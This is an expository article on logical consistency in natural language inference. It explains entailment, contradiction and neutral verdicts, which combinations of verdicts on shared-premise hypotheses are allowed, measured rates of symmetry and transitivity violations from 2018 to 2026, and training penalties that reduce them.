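# Logical consistency across related hypotheses in natural language inference, and how to enforce it at inference time

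## What natural language inference is, and when two verdicts on one premise conflict

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model takes a premise as given and judges a hypothesis against it. It returns one of three verdicts: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. Researchers use the task to test how well a system handles meaning. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, names summarization, information retrieval and question answering among the applications that rely on NLI.

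The standard example uses photo captions. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed paid workers a caption without its photo, and each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may not be puppies and the caption doesn't mention a stick.

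The label that counts as correct, the gold label, is a majority opinion. For about a tenth of the corpus, four more annotators judged each pair, and a label became gold if at least three of the five people chose it. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% got no gold label. Annotators agreed least on the neutral label.

A premise P entails a hypothesis H if H is true whenever P is (P ⊨ H), contradicts H if H is false whenever P is true (P ⊨ ¬H), and is neutral if neither holds. MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* gives these definitions alongside an older two-label version, which merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" and so doesn't distinguish hypotheses the premise rules out from those it leaves open. The first three Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions, the field's early shared tests, used the two-label version. Some other datasets,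 including one built from clinical trial reports, drop neutral and use only entailment and contradiction.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

BERT, a neural language model from Google, shows the usual steps. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, join the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two texts. Every word piece also carries a learned vector that marks which text it belongs to. Inside the network each piece draws on all the others, so the model does compare premise and hypothesis closely. At the position of the front marker the network produces a single vector c, which in the smaller BERT model has 768 numbers. The classifier multiplies c by a matrix W with one row for each label:

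z = Wc

This gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

If the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the verdict would be entailment. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, which falls as the probability of the gold label rises. Each labeled pair contributes a separate term to the loss.

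The classifier scores each hypothesis separately. Softmax makes the three probabilities for one hypothesis add up to one, but no such constraint applies across hypotheses. On the same premise, a classifier can give "The dogs are running" an entailment probability of 0.8 and "The dogs are asleep" one of 0.7, even though the two conflict. Both scores come from the same weights, so similar inputs tend to get similar outputs, but this helps little when two hypotheses differ by one word that reverses the meaning.

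Other designs have the same gap. The neural network that Bowman and colleagues trained in 2015 encoded each sentence separately and then classified the two vectors together, but still handled one pair at a time. *Natural Language Processing for Aligning Readings with Learning Objectives* (2026) used a biomedical model derived from BERT to score research abstracts against the learning objectives of a dental course, again pair by pair. Prompting a large language model does not necessarily change this. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that contains one premise and one hypothesis and asks for a one-word label.

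### Which verdicts can stand together

Two hypotheses judged against the same premise form a shared-premise pair. Such pairs are easy to find. In SNLI, each premise appears with up to three hypotheses (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026, *Reverse-engineering NLI*). Whether the two verdicts conflict depends on how the hypotheses relate to each other.

We can picture each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. A premise P entails a hypothesis H if all the P situations lie inside H, contradicts H if they all lie outside, and is neutral if some lie inside and some outside. If H1 entails H2, as "The dogs are running" entails "The dogs are moving", then the H1 set lies inside the H2 set, so any premise that entails H1 must also entail H2. A neutral verdict on H1 also conflicts with a contradiction verdict on H2, because a premise that excludes all movement excludes running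 too.

If H1 and H2 are mutually exclusive, like "The dogs are sitting" and "The dogs are lying down," their sets do not overlap. A premise that entails one must therefore contradict the other. A premise can also contradict both, as the caption about the running dogs does.

Two hypotheses are complementary if exactly one of them is true in every situation. "There is a stick in the field" and "There is no stick in the field" are complementary. A premise that contradicts one must entail the other, and a premise that is neutral toward one must be neutral toward the other. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, write this as a fixed map from the label of a hypothesis to the label of its negation, in which true and false swap and unknown stays unknown.

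The table lists all nine combinations of verdicts for each relation, with the verdict on H1 first. E stands for entailment, N for neutral and C for contradiction.

| Relation between H1 and H2 | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| H1 entails H2 | E–E, N–E, N–N, C–E, C–N, C–C | E–N, E–C, N–C |
| Mutually exclusive, not complementary | E–C, C–E, N–N, N–C, C–N, C–C | E–E, E–N, N–E |
| Complementary | E–C, C–E, N–N | E–E, E–N, N–E, N–C, C–N, C–C |

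The first two rows follow from four rules in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). The best known is "if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z". In the paper's example, the premise P is "John is on a train to Berlin", and the hypotheses are H, "John is traveling to Berlin", and Z, "John is having lunch in Berlin". A publicly available NLI model broke the rule by predicting that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, but not that P contradicts Z.

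The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that the premise describes something possible, because an impossible premise entails every hypothesis and its negation. Blanck and colleagues observe that captions of real photos meet this condition, though this doesn't guarantee that the labels in actual datasets follow all the table's rules. The second is that the sentences concern the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which are incompatible only if the sentences describe the same boat and the same sinking. The Berlin example also assumes that the sentences refer to the same time, since John could have lunch in Berlin after arriving.

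### Why exclusive and complementary pairs need different rules

Logicians have distinguished the two relations since Aristotle. In the traditional vocabulary, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition*, "every man is just" and "no man is just" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Every man is just" and "some man is not just" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. The NLI label "contradiction" covers both relations, so an NLI model's finding that H1 contradicts H2 supports only the middle row of the table. The bottom row also requires that at least one of the hypotheses must be true.

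MacCartney and Manning note that most antonym pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", exclude each other but can both fail to apply. They put these pairs in the same class as "cat" and "dog". Inserting "not" is a safer way to form a complementary pair, such as "did sleep" and "didn't sleep", in which exactly one must be true.

Confusing these relations causes errors when software enforces them. For the sitting dogs and the dogs lying down, the correct verdicts are both contradiction. A program that treats the pair as complementary will reject this combination and make at least one verdict wrong. The terminology in the literature does not always prevent this confusion. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which tests language models for several kinds of consistency, uses "mutual exclusivity" for constraints that involve exclusive-or, which for two statements means that exactly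 one is true.

For statements that are either true or false, the same paper gives implication an informativeness of 0.415 and negation consistency 1.0, where a higher number means a stricter constraint. These figures match the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of combinations that satisfy the constraint, which is three out of four for implication and two out of four for negation. Applied to the nine combinations above, the same formula gives about 0.58 for each of the first two rows and 1.58 for complementary pairs. In a complementary pair, any verdict on one hypothesis determines the verdict on the other, while in an exclusive pair only an entailment verdict does.

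With only two labels, the difference between complementary and exclusive hypotheses depends on which labels are used. If the labels are entailment and non-entailment, both relations require only that the model not mark both hypotheses as entailed. If they are entailment and contradiction, complementary hypotheses must get opposite labels, while exclusive ones may both get contradiction.

### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

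Li and colleagues call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. Predictions can easily be incorrect without being inconsistent. For the premise about running dogs, the gold label is entailment for H1, "The dogs are moving", and contradiction for H2, "The dogs are lying still". These hypotheses are mutually exclusive but not complementary, since both would be false if the dogs were sitting still.

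| Verdict on H1 | Verdict on H2 | Consistent? | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Entailment | Entailment | No | 1 of 2 |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The verdicts in the last row are consistent with each other and would fit two dogs lying in a field, but both are wrong. Suppose a program tries to repair the second row. Changing the verdict on H2 to contradiction makes both verdicts correct, while changing the verdict on H1 to contradiction produces the last row, where both are wrong. Both changes satisfy the rule, so the rule can't determine which verdict the program should trust.

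As long as the gold labels obey the rule, two verdicts that break it cannot both be correct, so a conflict reveals an error even in unlabeled data. But verdicts that don't conflict can still be wrong. A model that answered neutral to everything would never break a rule in the first table, because every row allows N–N, yet it would be useless.

Huang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark hypotheses as true, false or unknown without writing out any reasoning. It answered "unknown" to 75.5% of them and was right on 42.2%.

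Some published "consistency" scores also measure correctness. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 350 questions to language models in five versions each and count a question as consistent only if all five answers are right. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for 60.3%. Five wrong answers that agree would count as inconsistent on this measure, but as consistent and incorrect under the definition of Li and colleagues.

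### Where agreement can be imposed

Verdicts can be made to agree through training, a joint model, or post-hoc repair. In training, Li and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that the model learns to reduce. For the rule in the Berlin example, the penalty is zero if the probability that P contradicts Z is at least the product of the other two probabilities (that P entails H, and that H contradicts Z), and it grows as that probability falls below the product. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes another training method, which adds examples that follow logically from existing ones. Both methods can make conflicts rarer, but neither guarantees agreement on the next pair. A joint model processes both hypotheses before giving either verdict, so each verdict can take both into account, unlike in an ordinary classifier. Post-hoc repair changes the verdicts without changing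 the trained model. It can enforce a rule without exception, provided that the program is given the relation between the hypotheses.

Huang and colleagues work with logical formulas, so a program can negate a hypothesis mechanically. Their method asks a language model about the hypothesis and about its negation. If both answers are definite and consistent, it keeps them. If both are definite but conflict, a further prompt chooses between them. If one or both are "unknown", it asks again, and a definite answer on one side then settles the other. On 204 test questions, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the method needed more than four model calls per question instead of one. For Claude, the number of truly open questions that received a definite answer also rose, from 13 to 21.

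## How often models break logical rules: measurements from 2018 to 2026

Researchers have measured how often models break logical rules on both standard NLI data and unlabeled sentences. Published violation rates range from below 1% to above 60%, but they are hard to compare because the studies used different sentences and different denominators.

### Searching for sentences that break a rule

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, tested three neural networks from the years before BERT. cBiLSTM reads the two sentences word by word, DAM matches words across them, and ESIM does both. The rules were:

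- Every sentence entails itself.
- If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
- If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A is neutral toward B, then B does not contradict A.
- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

The third and fourth rules are redundant. If B contradicted A, then A would contradict B by symmetry, but a model gives each ordered pair only one label.

To measure how badly a network breaks a rule, Minervini and Riedel compare the probability of the rule's "if" part with that of its "then" part:

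score = max(0, p(if) − p(then))

If a network gives 0.9 to "A contradicts B" and 0.2 to "B contradicts A", the score is 0.7. When the "if" part of a rule contains two conditions, the score uses the lower of their probabilities.

A program then searches for sentences with high scores. It starts from ordinary sentences, changes a word or adds or removes a phrase, and keeps the highest-scoring variants. A language model filters out variants that are too improbable as English. In one case the program started from "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman" and two copies of "A male is getting a drink of water", and changed "male" to "man" in one copy. DAM predicted that the boy sentence entails the "male" sentence and that the "male" sentence entails the "man" sentence, but not that the boy sentence entails the "man" sentence. These predictions break the transitivity rule,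 and the score for that rule rose from 0.00 to 0.94. The second prediction was wrong, since a male who is drinking may be a boy, but DAM was right not to predict that the boy sentence entails the "man" sentence.

Conflicts were common even on unedited sentences. On the SNLI training data, cBiLSTM failed to predict that a sentence entails itself in 24% of cases, compared with 0.1% for DAM and 1.0% for ESIM. All three models broke the symmetry rule more often: when they predicted that a premise contradicts a hypothesis, they failed to predict the reverse contradiction in 46% (cBiLSTM), 17% (DAM) and 10% (ESIM) of cases. For example, DAM predicted a contradiction between "A woman dressed in green is rollerskating outside at an event" and "A woman dressed in green is not rollerskating" in only one order.

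### How the adversarial test sets came about

Minervini and Riedel also built test sets to measure accuracy, using ordinary pairs from the SNLI test set instead of the edited sentences. They scored the pairs on the first four rules, in both orders, and took the 100, 500 or 1,000 with the highest scores. Each pair appears twice in a set, once in its original order with its SNLI label and once with premise and hypothesis swapped and a label assigned by hand. For example, "Two people are surfing in the ocean" entails "There are people outside", but the swapped pair is neutral. The nine sets, one for each combination of three networks and three set sizes, were later used to test a solver that chooses verdicts jointly.

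This selection by itself produces low scores. If a network predicts a contradiction in only one order, and the labels obey the symmetry rule, at most one of its two predictions can be right. On the 100 pairs chosen with their own scores, the three networks got between 47% and 52% right.

Minervini and Riedel then trained the networks further, using the score on newly generated examples as a penalty. Accuracy on those sets rose, from 51.5% to 92.5% for cBiLSTM, the 79.6% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. But every network gained most on the 100-pair set chosen for its own conflicts. DAM gained 36 points there, 16 on the set chosen with ESIM and 12 on the set chosen with cBiLSTM. The two smaller gains are better evidence that the training helps in general, because DAM's own mistakes did not determine which pairs went into those sets.

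On the ordinary SNLI test set, no network gained more than 0.3 points. On MultiNLI, a second large corpus with hypotheses collected in the same way, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 points.

### Global and conditional violation rates

In 2019 Li and colleagues made similar measurements on BERT. With E, C and N for the three verdicts, their symmetry rule is

C(P, H) if and only if C(H, P)

and their four transitivity rules are

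E(P, H) and E(H, Z) → E(P, Z)

E(P, H) and C(H, Z) → C(P, Z)

N(P, H) and E(H, Z) → not C(P, Z)

N(P, H) and C(H, Z) → not E(P, Z)

Every count of violations assumes that such rules fit what annotators mean by the labels, which some researchers dispute.

Li and colleagues define two rates:

global rate ρ = cases that break a rule / all cases

conditional rate τ = cases that break a rule / cases where a rule's "if" part holds

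Suppose a model judges 1,000 triples of sentences. The "if" part of a rule holds in 50 of them, and the model breaks the rule in 20 of those 50. The global rate (ρ) is 2% and the conditional rate (τ) is 40%. If, after more training, the "if" part holds in only 5 triples and the model breaks the rule in 2 of them, the global rate falls to 0.2% but the conditional rate stays at 40%. In general, ρ equals τ multiplied by the share of triples where the "if" part holds.

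Li and colleagues tested models on 100,000 unlabeled sentence triples from MS COCO, a collection of photo captions. Each triple contains random captions on the same topic. To test symmetry, they ran the models on the first two sentences of each triple in both orders. One BERT model, trained on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, predicted the following labels.

| Verdict on (P, H) | (H, P): entailment | (H, P): contradiction | (H, P): neutral |
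|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| Contradiction | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
| Neutral | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

BERT predicted a contradiction in exactly one order for 16,091 pairs (1,491 + 1,508 + 6,459 + 6,633), so the global rate is 16.1%. It predicted a contradiction in both orders for the 10,712 pairs in the middle cell, which brings the total with a contradiction in at least one order to 26,803. The conditional rate is therefore 16,091 / 26,803, or 60.0%.

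Averaged over three training runs, BERT's conditional violation rate was 59.6% for symmetry and 14.8% for transitivity. Its global rates were 18.1% and 4.5%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, did about as well, with conditional rates of 53.6% and 16.0%. More labeled data reduced only symmetry violations. BERT's conditional rate for symmetry was 71.7% when trained on 1% of the data, compared with 59.6% on all of it, but its transitivity rate was slightly lower with less data, at 13.4%.

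### Why the same rule gives 10% in one study and 60% in another

Minervini and Riedel report a symmetry violation rate of 9.8% for ESIM, while Li and colleagues report about 60% for BERT, which is the more accurate model on SNLI. Part of the gap arises because the two papers use different formulas. Minervini and Riedel divide by the number of pairs that a model labels contradictory in their original order, while Li and colleagues divide by the number it labels contradictory in either order, and so also count conflicts where only the swapped pair is labeled contradictory. Both papers give the raw counts needed to calculate all the rates for each model.

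| Model and sentence pairs | Global | Conditional, original order | Conditional, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM, SNLI training pairs | 25.2% | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| DAM, SNLI training pairs | 12.7% | 16.7% | 32.8% |
| ESIM, SNLI training pairs | 7.5% | 9.8% | 20.4% |
| BERT, random caption pairs | 16.1% | 42.7% | 60.0% |

Changing the formula doubles ESIM's rate, but BERT's is still three times as high. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the test sentences. The older networks classified pairs from their own training data, in which workers wrote a third of the hypotheses to be definitely false. Two random captions about the same topic often have no such clear relation.

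A later study of BERT on SNLI, *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), supports this explanation. It swapped the two sentences in 3,237 pairs with the gold label "contradiction", and the smaller BERT model changed its prediction on 12.1% of them. The model's transitivity rate was 4.0%, counting only triples where it had classified both "if" pairs correctly.

Jang and colleagues also had to alter the transitivity rules. The original rules require the hypothesis of one pair to be the premise of another, while SNLI has several hypotheses for each premise. One altered rule is "if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z", which is not always valid. A caption about dogs running in a field entails "There are dogs in the field" and contradicts "The dogs are asleep", but dogs in a field can be asleep. Jang and colleagues noticed that the altered rules failed for some triples, so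 they paid workers to check the triples. They kept a triple if at least two of three workers agreed that it followed the rule, so the 4.0% was measured on a filtered set.

*BECEL* also sorts out several meanings of "consistency". Semantic consistency means making the same decision on texts with the same meaning, and factual consistency means producing output that fits known facts and the given context. Logical consistency means making decisions without logical contradiction. Symmetry and transitivity belong here, and so does negational consistency, which requires a different decision when a text takes on the opposite meaning. (A fourth logical type, additive consistency, applies to tasks that classify single texts: if two texts get the same label, the two joined together should get it too.)

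Negational consistency matters most for shared-premise pairs, and measurements of it depended heavily on the dataset. Jang and colleagues took hypotheses that the premise entails and reversed their meaning. The smaller BERT model gave the same label after the reversal in 15.9% of cases on SNLI, but in 76.9% on data from the Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions. They attribute the better SNLI result mainly to a shortcut. About 68% of the SNLI training pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are labeled contradiction, so a model can get these cases right by reacting to the word "not".

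Large language models still break the simplest rules, though less often. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports tests of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on sentences from research mathematics. About a tenth of the contradictions, 49 in all, were labeled as contradictions in only one order of the two sentences. In 3 of 2,312 trials, a model failed to recognize that a sentence entails itself. One model answered neutral, explaining that the two sentences were identical and so "there is no logical inference or contradiction between them".

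### Training against the rules

Li and colleagues trained BERT with the usual loss on labeled pairs plus a penalty for each kind of rule:

L = L_labels + λ_sym · L_sym + λ_tran · L_tran

The weights λ set how much the penalties count. For symmetry, the penalty on a pair is

|log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

where c is the probability of contradiction. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a penalty of log 3, about 1.1. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give exactly the same penalty, even though neither order would get the verdict contradiction. This makes almost any pair of sentences usable for training. In the first pass through the data, more than 97% of the unlabeled pairs produced a symmetry penalty, while only 7% to 12% of the triples produced a transitivity penalty.

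The penalties need no gold labels. Li and colleagues applied them to swapped copies of the labeled pairs, along with 100,000 caption pairs and 100,000 caption triples that were separate from the test captions. For comparison, they gave another BERT model a second round of ordinary training without penalties.

| | Second round without penalties | With all penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, global | 19.3% | 1.1% |
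| Symmetry, conditional | 59.7% | 25.5% |
| Transitivity, global | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Transitivity, conditional | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| SNLI accuracy | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| MultiNLI accuracy | 84.0% | 84.2% |

The violation rates fell steeply while accuracy hardly changed. One model can also be more consistent than another but much less accurate. BERT trained with penalties but only 1% of the labels had a conditional symmetry violation rate of 34.0%, compared with 59.6% for ordinary BERT trained with all the labels. Its SNLI accuracy, however, was almost ten points lower, at 80.6%.

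Part of the improvement came from BERT predicting neutral more often. The number of test pairs it labeled neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425, while the number it labeled contradictory in both orders fell from 10,712 to 4,025.

The form of the penalty helps explain the shift. Suppose the two conditions of the rule in the Berlin example have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.24. The product of the first two is 0.72, three times the last, so the penalty is log 3. The model can avoid it by becoming more confident that P contradicts Z, or by becoming less confident about either condition. Any of these changes lowers the penalty, whether or not it is correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that without labeled data the penalties can push every verdict to neutral.

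The labeled pairs limit this tendency as long as the penalties have small weights. With the full training data, Li and colleagues set the weight to 0.001 for the caption triples and 0.1 for the caption pairs. Larger weights clearly lowered accuracy on the development data, especially for SNLI. The researchers suspect that the push toward neutral spread to SNLI's labeled pairs because SNLI also consists of photo captions.

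Li and colleagues expected more neutral predictions because two random captions usually neither entail nor contradict each other. This is plausible, and ordinary BERT's 18,679 contradictions in 100,000 random pairs does seem too high. But the captions have no gold labels, so nobody knows how many of the new neutral predictions are correct. The standard test sets can't show this either, because they contain the three labels in equal numbers, and Li and colleagues consider the total of about 7,000 neutral pairs far too small to represent the unlimited number of unrelated sentences.

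### A lower global rate without better reasoning

The results for each transitivity rule show whether the model learned to follow the rule or mostly stopped meeting its conditions. The last column is the global rate divided by the conditional rate, which gives the share of triples where the "if" part held. This share is approximate because the published rates have only one decimal place.

| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate | "If" part held |
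|---|---|---|---|
| E and E → E | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% | 4.4% → 1.3% |
| E and C → C | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% |
| N and E → not C | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% | 13% → 11% |
| N and C → not E | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% | 11% → 2% |

For "E and C → C", the rule in the Berlin example, training with penalties cut the global rate by almost nine tenths. Ordinary BERT broke the rule in about 1,800 of the 100,000 triples, while the model trained with penalties broke it in about 200. But the number of triples that met the rule's conditions also fell, from about 3,600 to about 400. When the model trained with penalties predicted that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, it still failed to predict that P contradicts Z almost half the time.

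By contrast, the conditions for "N and E → not C" held about as often as before, but the conditional violation rate fell from 9.0% to 1.8%, so the model followed this rule better. A shift toward neutral would also help here, since a neutral verdict on P and Z always satisfies the rule.

The table also shows why the overall transitivity rate of 15% is much lower than the 49.6% for "E and C → C". Rules that start with a neutral verdict make up about three quarters of the cases where any of the four applies, and they are easier to satisfy. Each forbids only one of the three possible verdicts on P and Z, while the other two rules each forbid two.

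Symmetry violations fell partly because the model predicted fewer contradictions and partly because its contradiction verdicts held up better when the sentences were swapped. In the single run with published counts, the share of pairs judged contradictory in either order fell from 26.8% to 5.3%. The conditional rate, the share of those pairs judged contradictory in only one order, fell from 60.0% to 24.4%.

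### Replacing one word with its antonym

Random captions are an inefficient test of "E and C → C" because they rarely meet its conditions. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, build sentences that meet them far more often. They take a premise P and a hypothesis H from an existing dataset and replace one word of H with its antonym. The new hypothesis, H′, forms a shared-premise pair with H. The two are often mutually exclusive, in which case the rule applies whenever P entails H.

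A program picks a noun, verb, adjective or adverb from a sentence and looks up its antonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings. It keeps those with the same part of speech and chooses the one closest in meaning to the rest of the sentence. A grammar checker and a BERT model that recognizes acceptable English then filter the results. Wu and Last also tried language models for this step, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In a comparison on 100 sentences, the models did about as well as WordNet but cost more to run.

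All the labels come from the model under test, so the method measures only whether they are consistent with each other. The model first classifies H against H′ and H′ against H. Wu and Last keep an example only if the model predicts entailment in both directions or contradiction in both. About 60% of the new hypotheses were mutual contradictions and about 20% mutual entailments, as when "ride" became "walk" in a sentence about a roller coaster. The method can test all four transitivity rules because it uses both kinds of pair, and includes premises that are neutral toward H as well as premises that entail it.

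Wu and Last tested four models trained for NLI on data that included MultiNLI. The table gives the share of violations on MultiNLI sentences before the slash and on SNLI sentences after it.

| Model | E and E → E | E and C → C | N and E → not C | N and C → not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 8.0% / 15.5% | 29.2% / 28.6% | 3.4% / 1.1% | 0.9% / 3.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 8.8% / 5.0% | 27.0% / 22.0% | 3.7% / 2.0% | 1.2% / 2.8% |
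| DeBERTa-large | 6.0% / 5.6% | 26.3% / 14.7% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 0.8% / 1.6% |
| ModernBERT-base | 9.9% / 19.4% | 35.5% / 16.6% | 4.8% / 5.7% | 1.8% / 0.8% |

Like BERT in 2019, the models had the most trouble with "E and C → C". One of them judged that a premise about possible future regulation entails "Regulation is a possibility for the future", and that this sentence contradicts "Regulation is a possibility for the past". But it also judged that the premise entails the sentence about the past.

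Higher accuracy on a dataset did not mean fewer conflicts. The models were right on 88% to 91% of the MultiNLI pairs but only 62% to 67% of the pairs from WANLI, a dataset of machine-written examples that people revised. They broke "E and C → C" less often on WANLI (12% to 17% of cases) than on MultiNLI. They broke it in 35% to 52% of cases on the third round of ANLI, which people wrote to fool NLI models.

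Some of the ANLI figures rest on very few examples. BART broke "E and E → E" in 50% of cases in the second round, but that round had only 156 new hypotheses. BART labeled about 25 of them as mutual entailments, and the rule applied only to those whose premise also entailed the original hypothesis.

The filter also removed between 12% and 27% of the new hypotheses on MultiNLI, depending on the model. The removed hypotheses include every case where a model labeled H and H′ contradictory in only one order, so the rates leave out conflicts that the symmetry rule would have caught.

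Automatic replacement also produces bad sentences. Wu and Last checked 200 of the resulting sentences by hand and found that 18% of those the acceptability model had passed were not acceptable. One sentence that stayed in the data was "Tons of people are uncollected around the statue", where "uncollected" had replaced "gathered". A violation on such a sentence is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary English.

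Even when an altered hypothesis is a good sentence, a model may misjudge how it relates to the original. Wu and Last changed "Nation officials in Chicago are involved in religious issues" to "secular issues". A model judged that the two hypotheses contradict each other and that the premise entails both. Wu and Last count the contradiction verdict as correct and the set of verdicts as inconsistent, since a premise cannot entail two contradictory hypotheses. But officials can be involved in religious and secular issues at once, so the contradiction verdict may be the mistake. A program that enforced the rule would change one of the entailment verdicts and leave the contradiction verdict in place.

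### Negation and abstention in newer models

Gu and Chen tested several newer language models in April 2026, using yes-or-no questions instead of NLI pairs. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the reworded version correctly for 98.7% of questions when the rewording only put the sentence in the passive voice. This fell to 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, reached at least 98% on all three.

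With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly for 94% of the questions with nested negations, up from 50%. But for questions about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%. Across the 250 versions of these questions, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, always incorrectly.

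## Whether the rules match what the labels mean: a 2026 study

Two verdicts conflict only if the rule they break is valid, and the rule's validity depends on what "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" mean. Blanck and colleagues examined this question for SNLI in January 2026. They call the rules "meta-inferential". A meta-inferential rule, such as the symmetry rule for contradiction, describes how several inference labels relate to one another.

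### Three readings of the labels

The first reading uses the material conditional, the "if" of classical propositional logic, where "if P then H" is false only when P is true and H is false. P entails H when "if P then H" is true, and P contradicts H when "if P then not H" is true. No pair can then be neutral, because both conditionals would have to be false, which would make H both false and true. Blanck and colleagues found two earlier papers that define the labels this way and overlook the problem.

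The other two readings cover every possible situation, not just the actual one. Under the strict conditional reading, which is the usual one, H is true in every possible situation where P is true. The existential import reading adds that P must be true in at least one possible situation. In the table, □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | P entails H | P contradicts H | P is neutral toward H |
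|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | P → H | P → ¬H | never |
| Strict conditional | □(P → H) | □(P → ¬H) | ◇(P and H) and ◇(P and ¬H) |
| Existential import | ◇P and □(P → H) | ◇P and □(P → ¬H) | whenever P neither entails nor contradicts H |

The last two readings give different labels only when the premise is impossible, as in "The dog is both asleep and awake". On the strict reading, this premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because no situation makes the premise true, so none can be a counterexample. On the existential import reading, it is neutral toward every hypothesis.

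On the strict reading, "A contradicts B" means that no possible situation makes both true, so the symmetry rule always holds. On the existential import reading, it can fail. "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is both asleep and awake", but in the opposite order the premise is impossible, so the label is neutral. The weaker rule "if A contradicts B, then B does not entail A" holds with existential import but can fail on the strict reading, where an impossible sentence entails everything.

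The four transitivity rules of Li and colleagues hold on both readings. For example, if P is possible and neutral toward H, then P and H are both true in some situation. If H entails Z, Z is also true in that situation, so P cannot contradict Z, as the rule "N and E → not C" requires. But the altered rule from *BECEL* can fail on both readings.

### Testing the rules on a trained model

Testing these rules requires sentences that occur in more than one pair. SNLI has some, in pairs that share a premise. To get more, Blanck and colleagues had a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 treat SNLI hypotheses as captions and write new hypotheses for them. This produced chains of a caption P, its hypothesis H, and a new hypothesis Z written for H. The researchers then formed new pairs by swapping P and H, combining P with Z in both orders, and pairing two hypotheses that share a premise.

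The classifier was RoBERTa+SE, which builds on a successor to BERT. Blanck and colleagues trained it on SNLI after replacing 75,000 of the pairs with machine-written ones. For the main results, they kept only cases where the classifier labeled the original pairs correctly, leaving 2,408 to 3,094 per rule. In the table, "can fail" refers only to cases with an impossible sentence.

| Rule | Strict conditional | Existential import | Classifier complied |
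|---|---|---|---|
| C(P, H) → C(H, P) | holds | can fail | 79.5% |
| C(P, H) → not E(H, P) | can fail | holds | 99.6% |
| E(P, H) → not C(H, P) | can fail | holds | 97.6% |
| N(P, H) → not C(H, P) | holds | can fail | 91.3% |
| E(P, H) and E(H, Z) → E(P, Z) | holds | holds | 96.8% |
| E(P, H) and C(H, Z) → C(P, Z) | holds | holds | 98.3% |
| N(P, H) and E(H, Z) → not C(P, Z) | holds | holds | 97.0% |
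| N(P, H) and C(H, Z) → not E(P, Z) | holds | holds | 99.7% |
| E(P, H1) and C(P, H2) → not E(H1, H2) | can fail | holds | 99.6% |
| E(P, H1) and N(P, H2) → N(H1, H2) | holds | holds | 95.6% |
| N(P, H1) and E(P, H2) → not C(H1, H2) | holds | holds | 93.3% |
| N(P, H1) and C(P, H2) → not E(H1, H2) | holds | holds | 99.2% |

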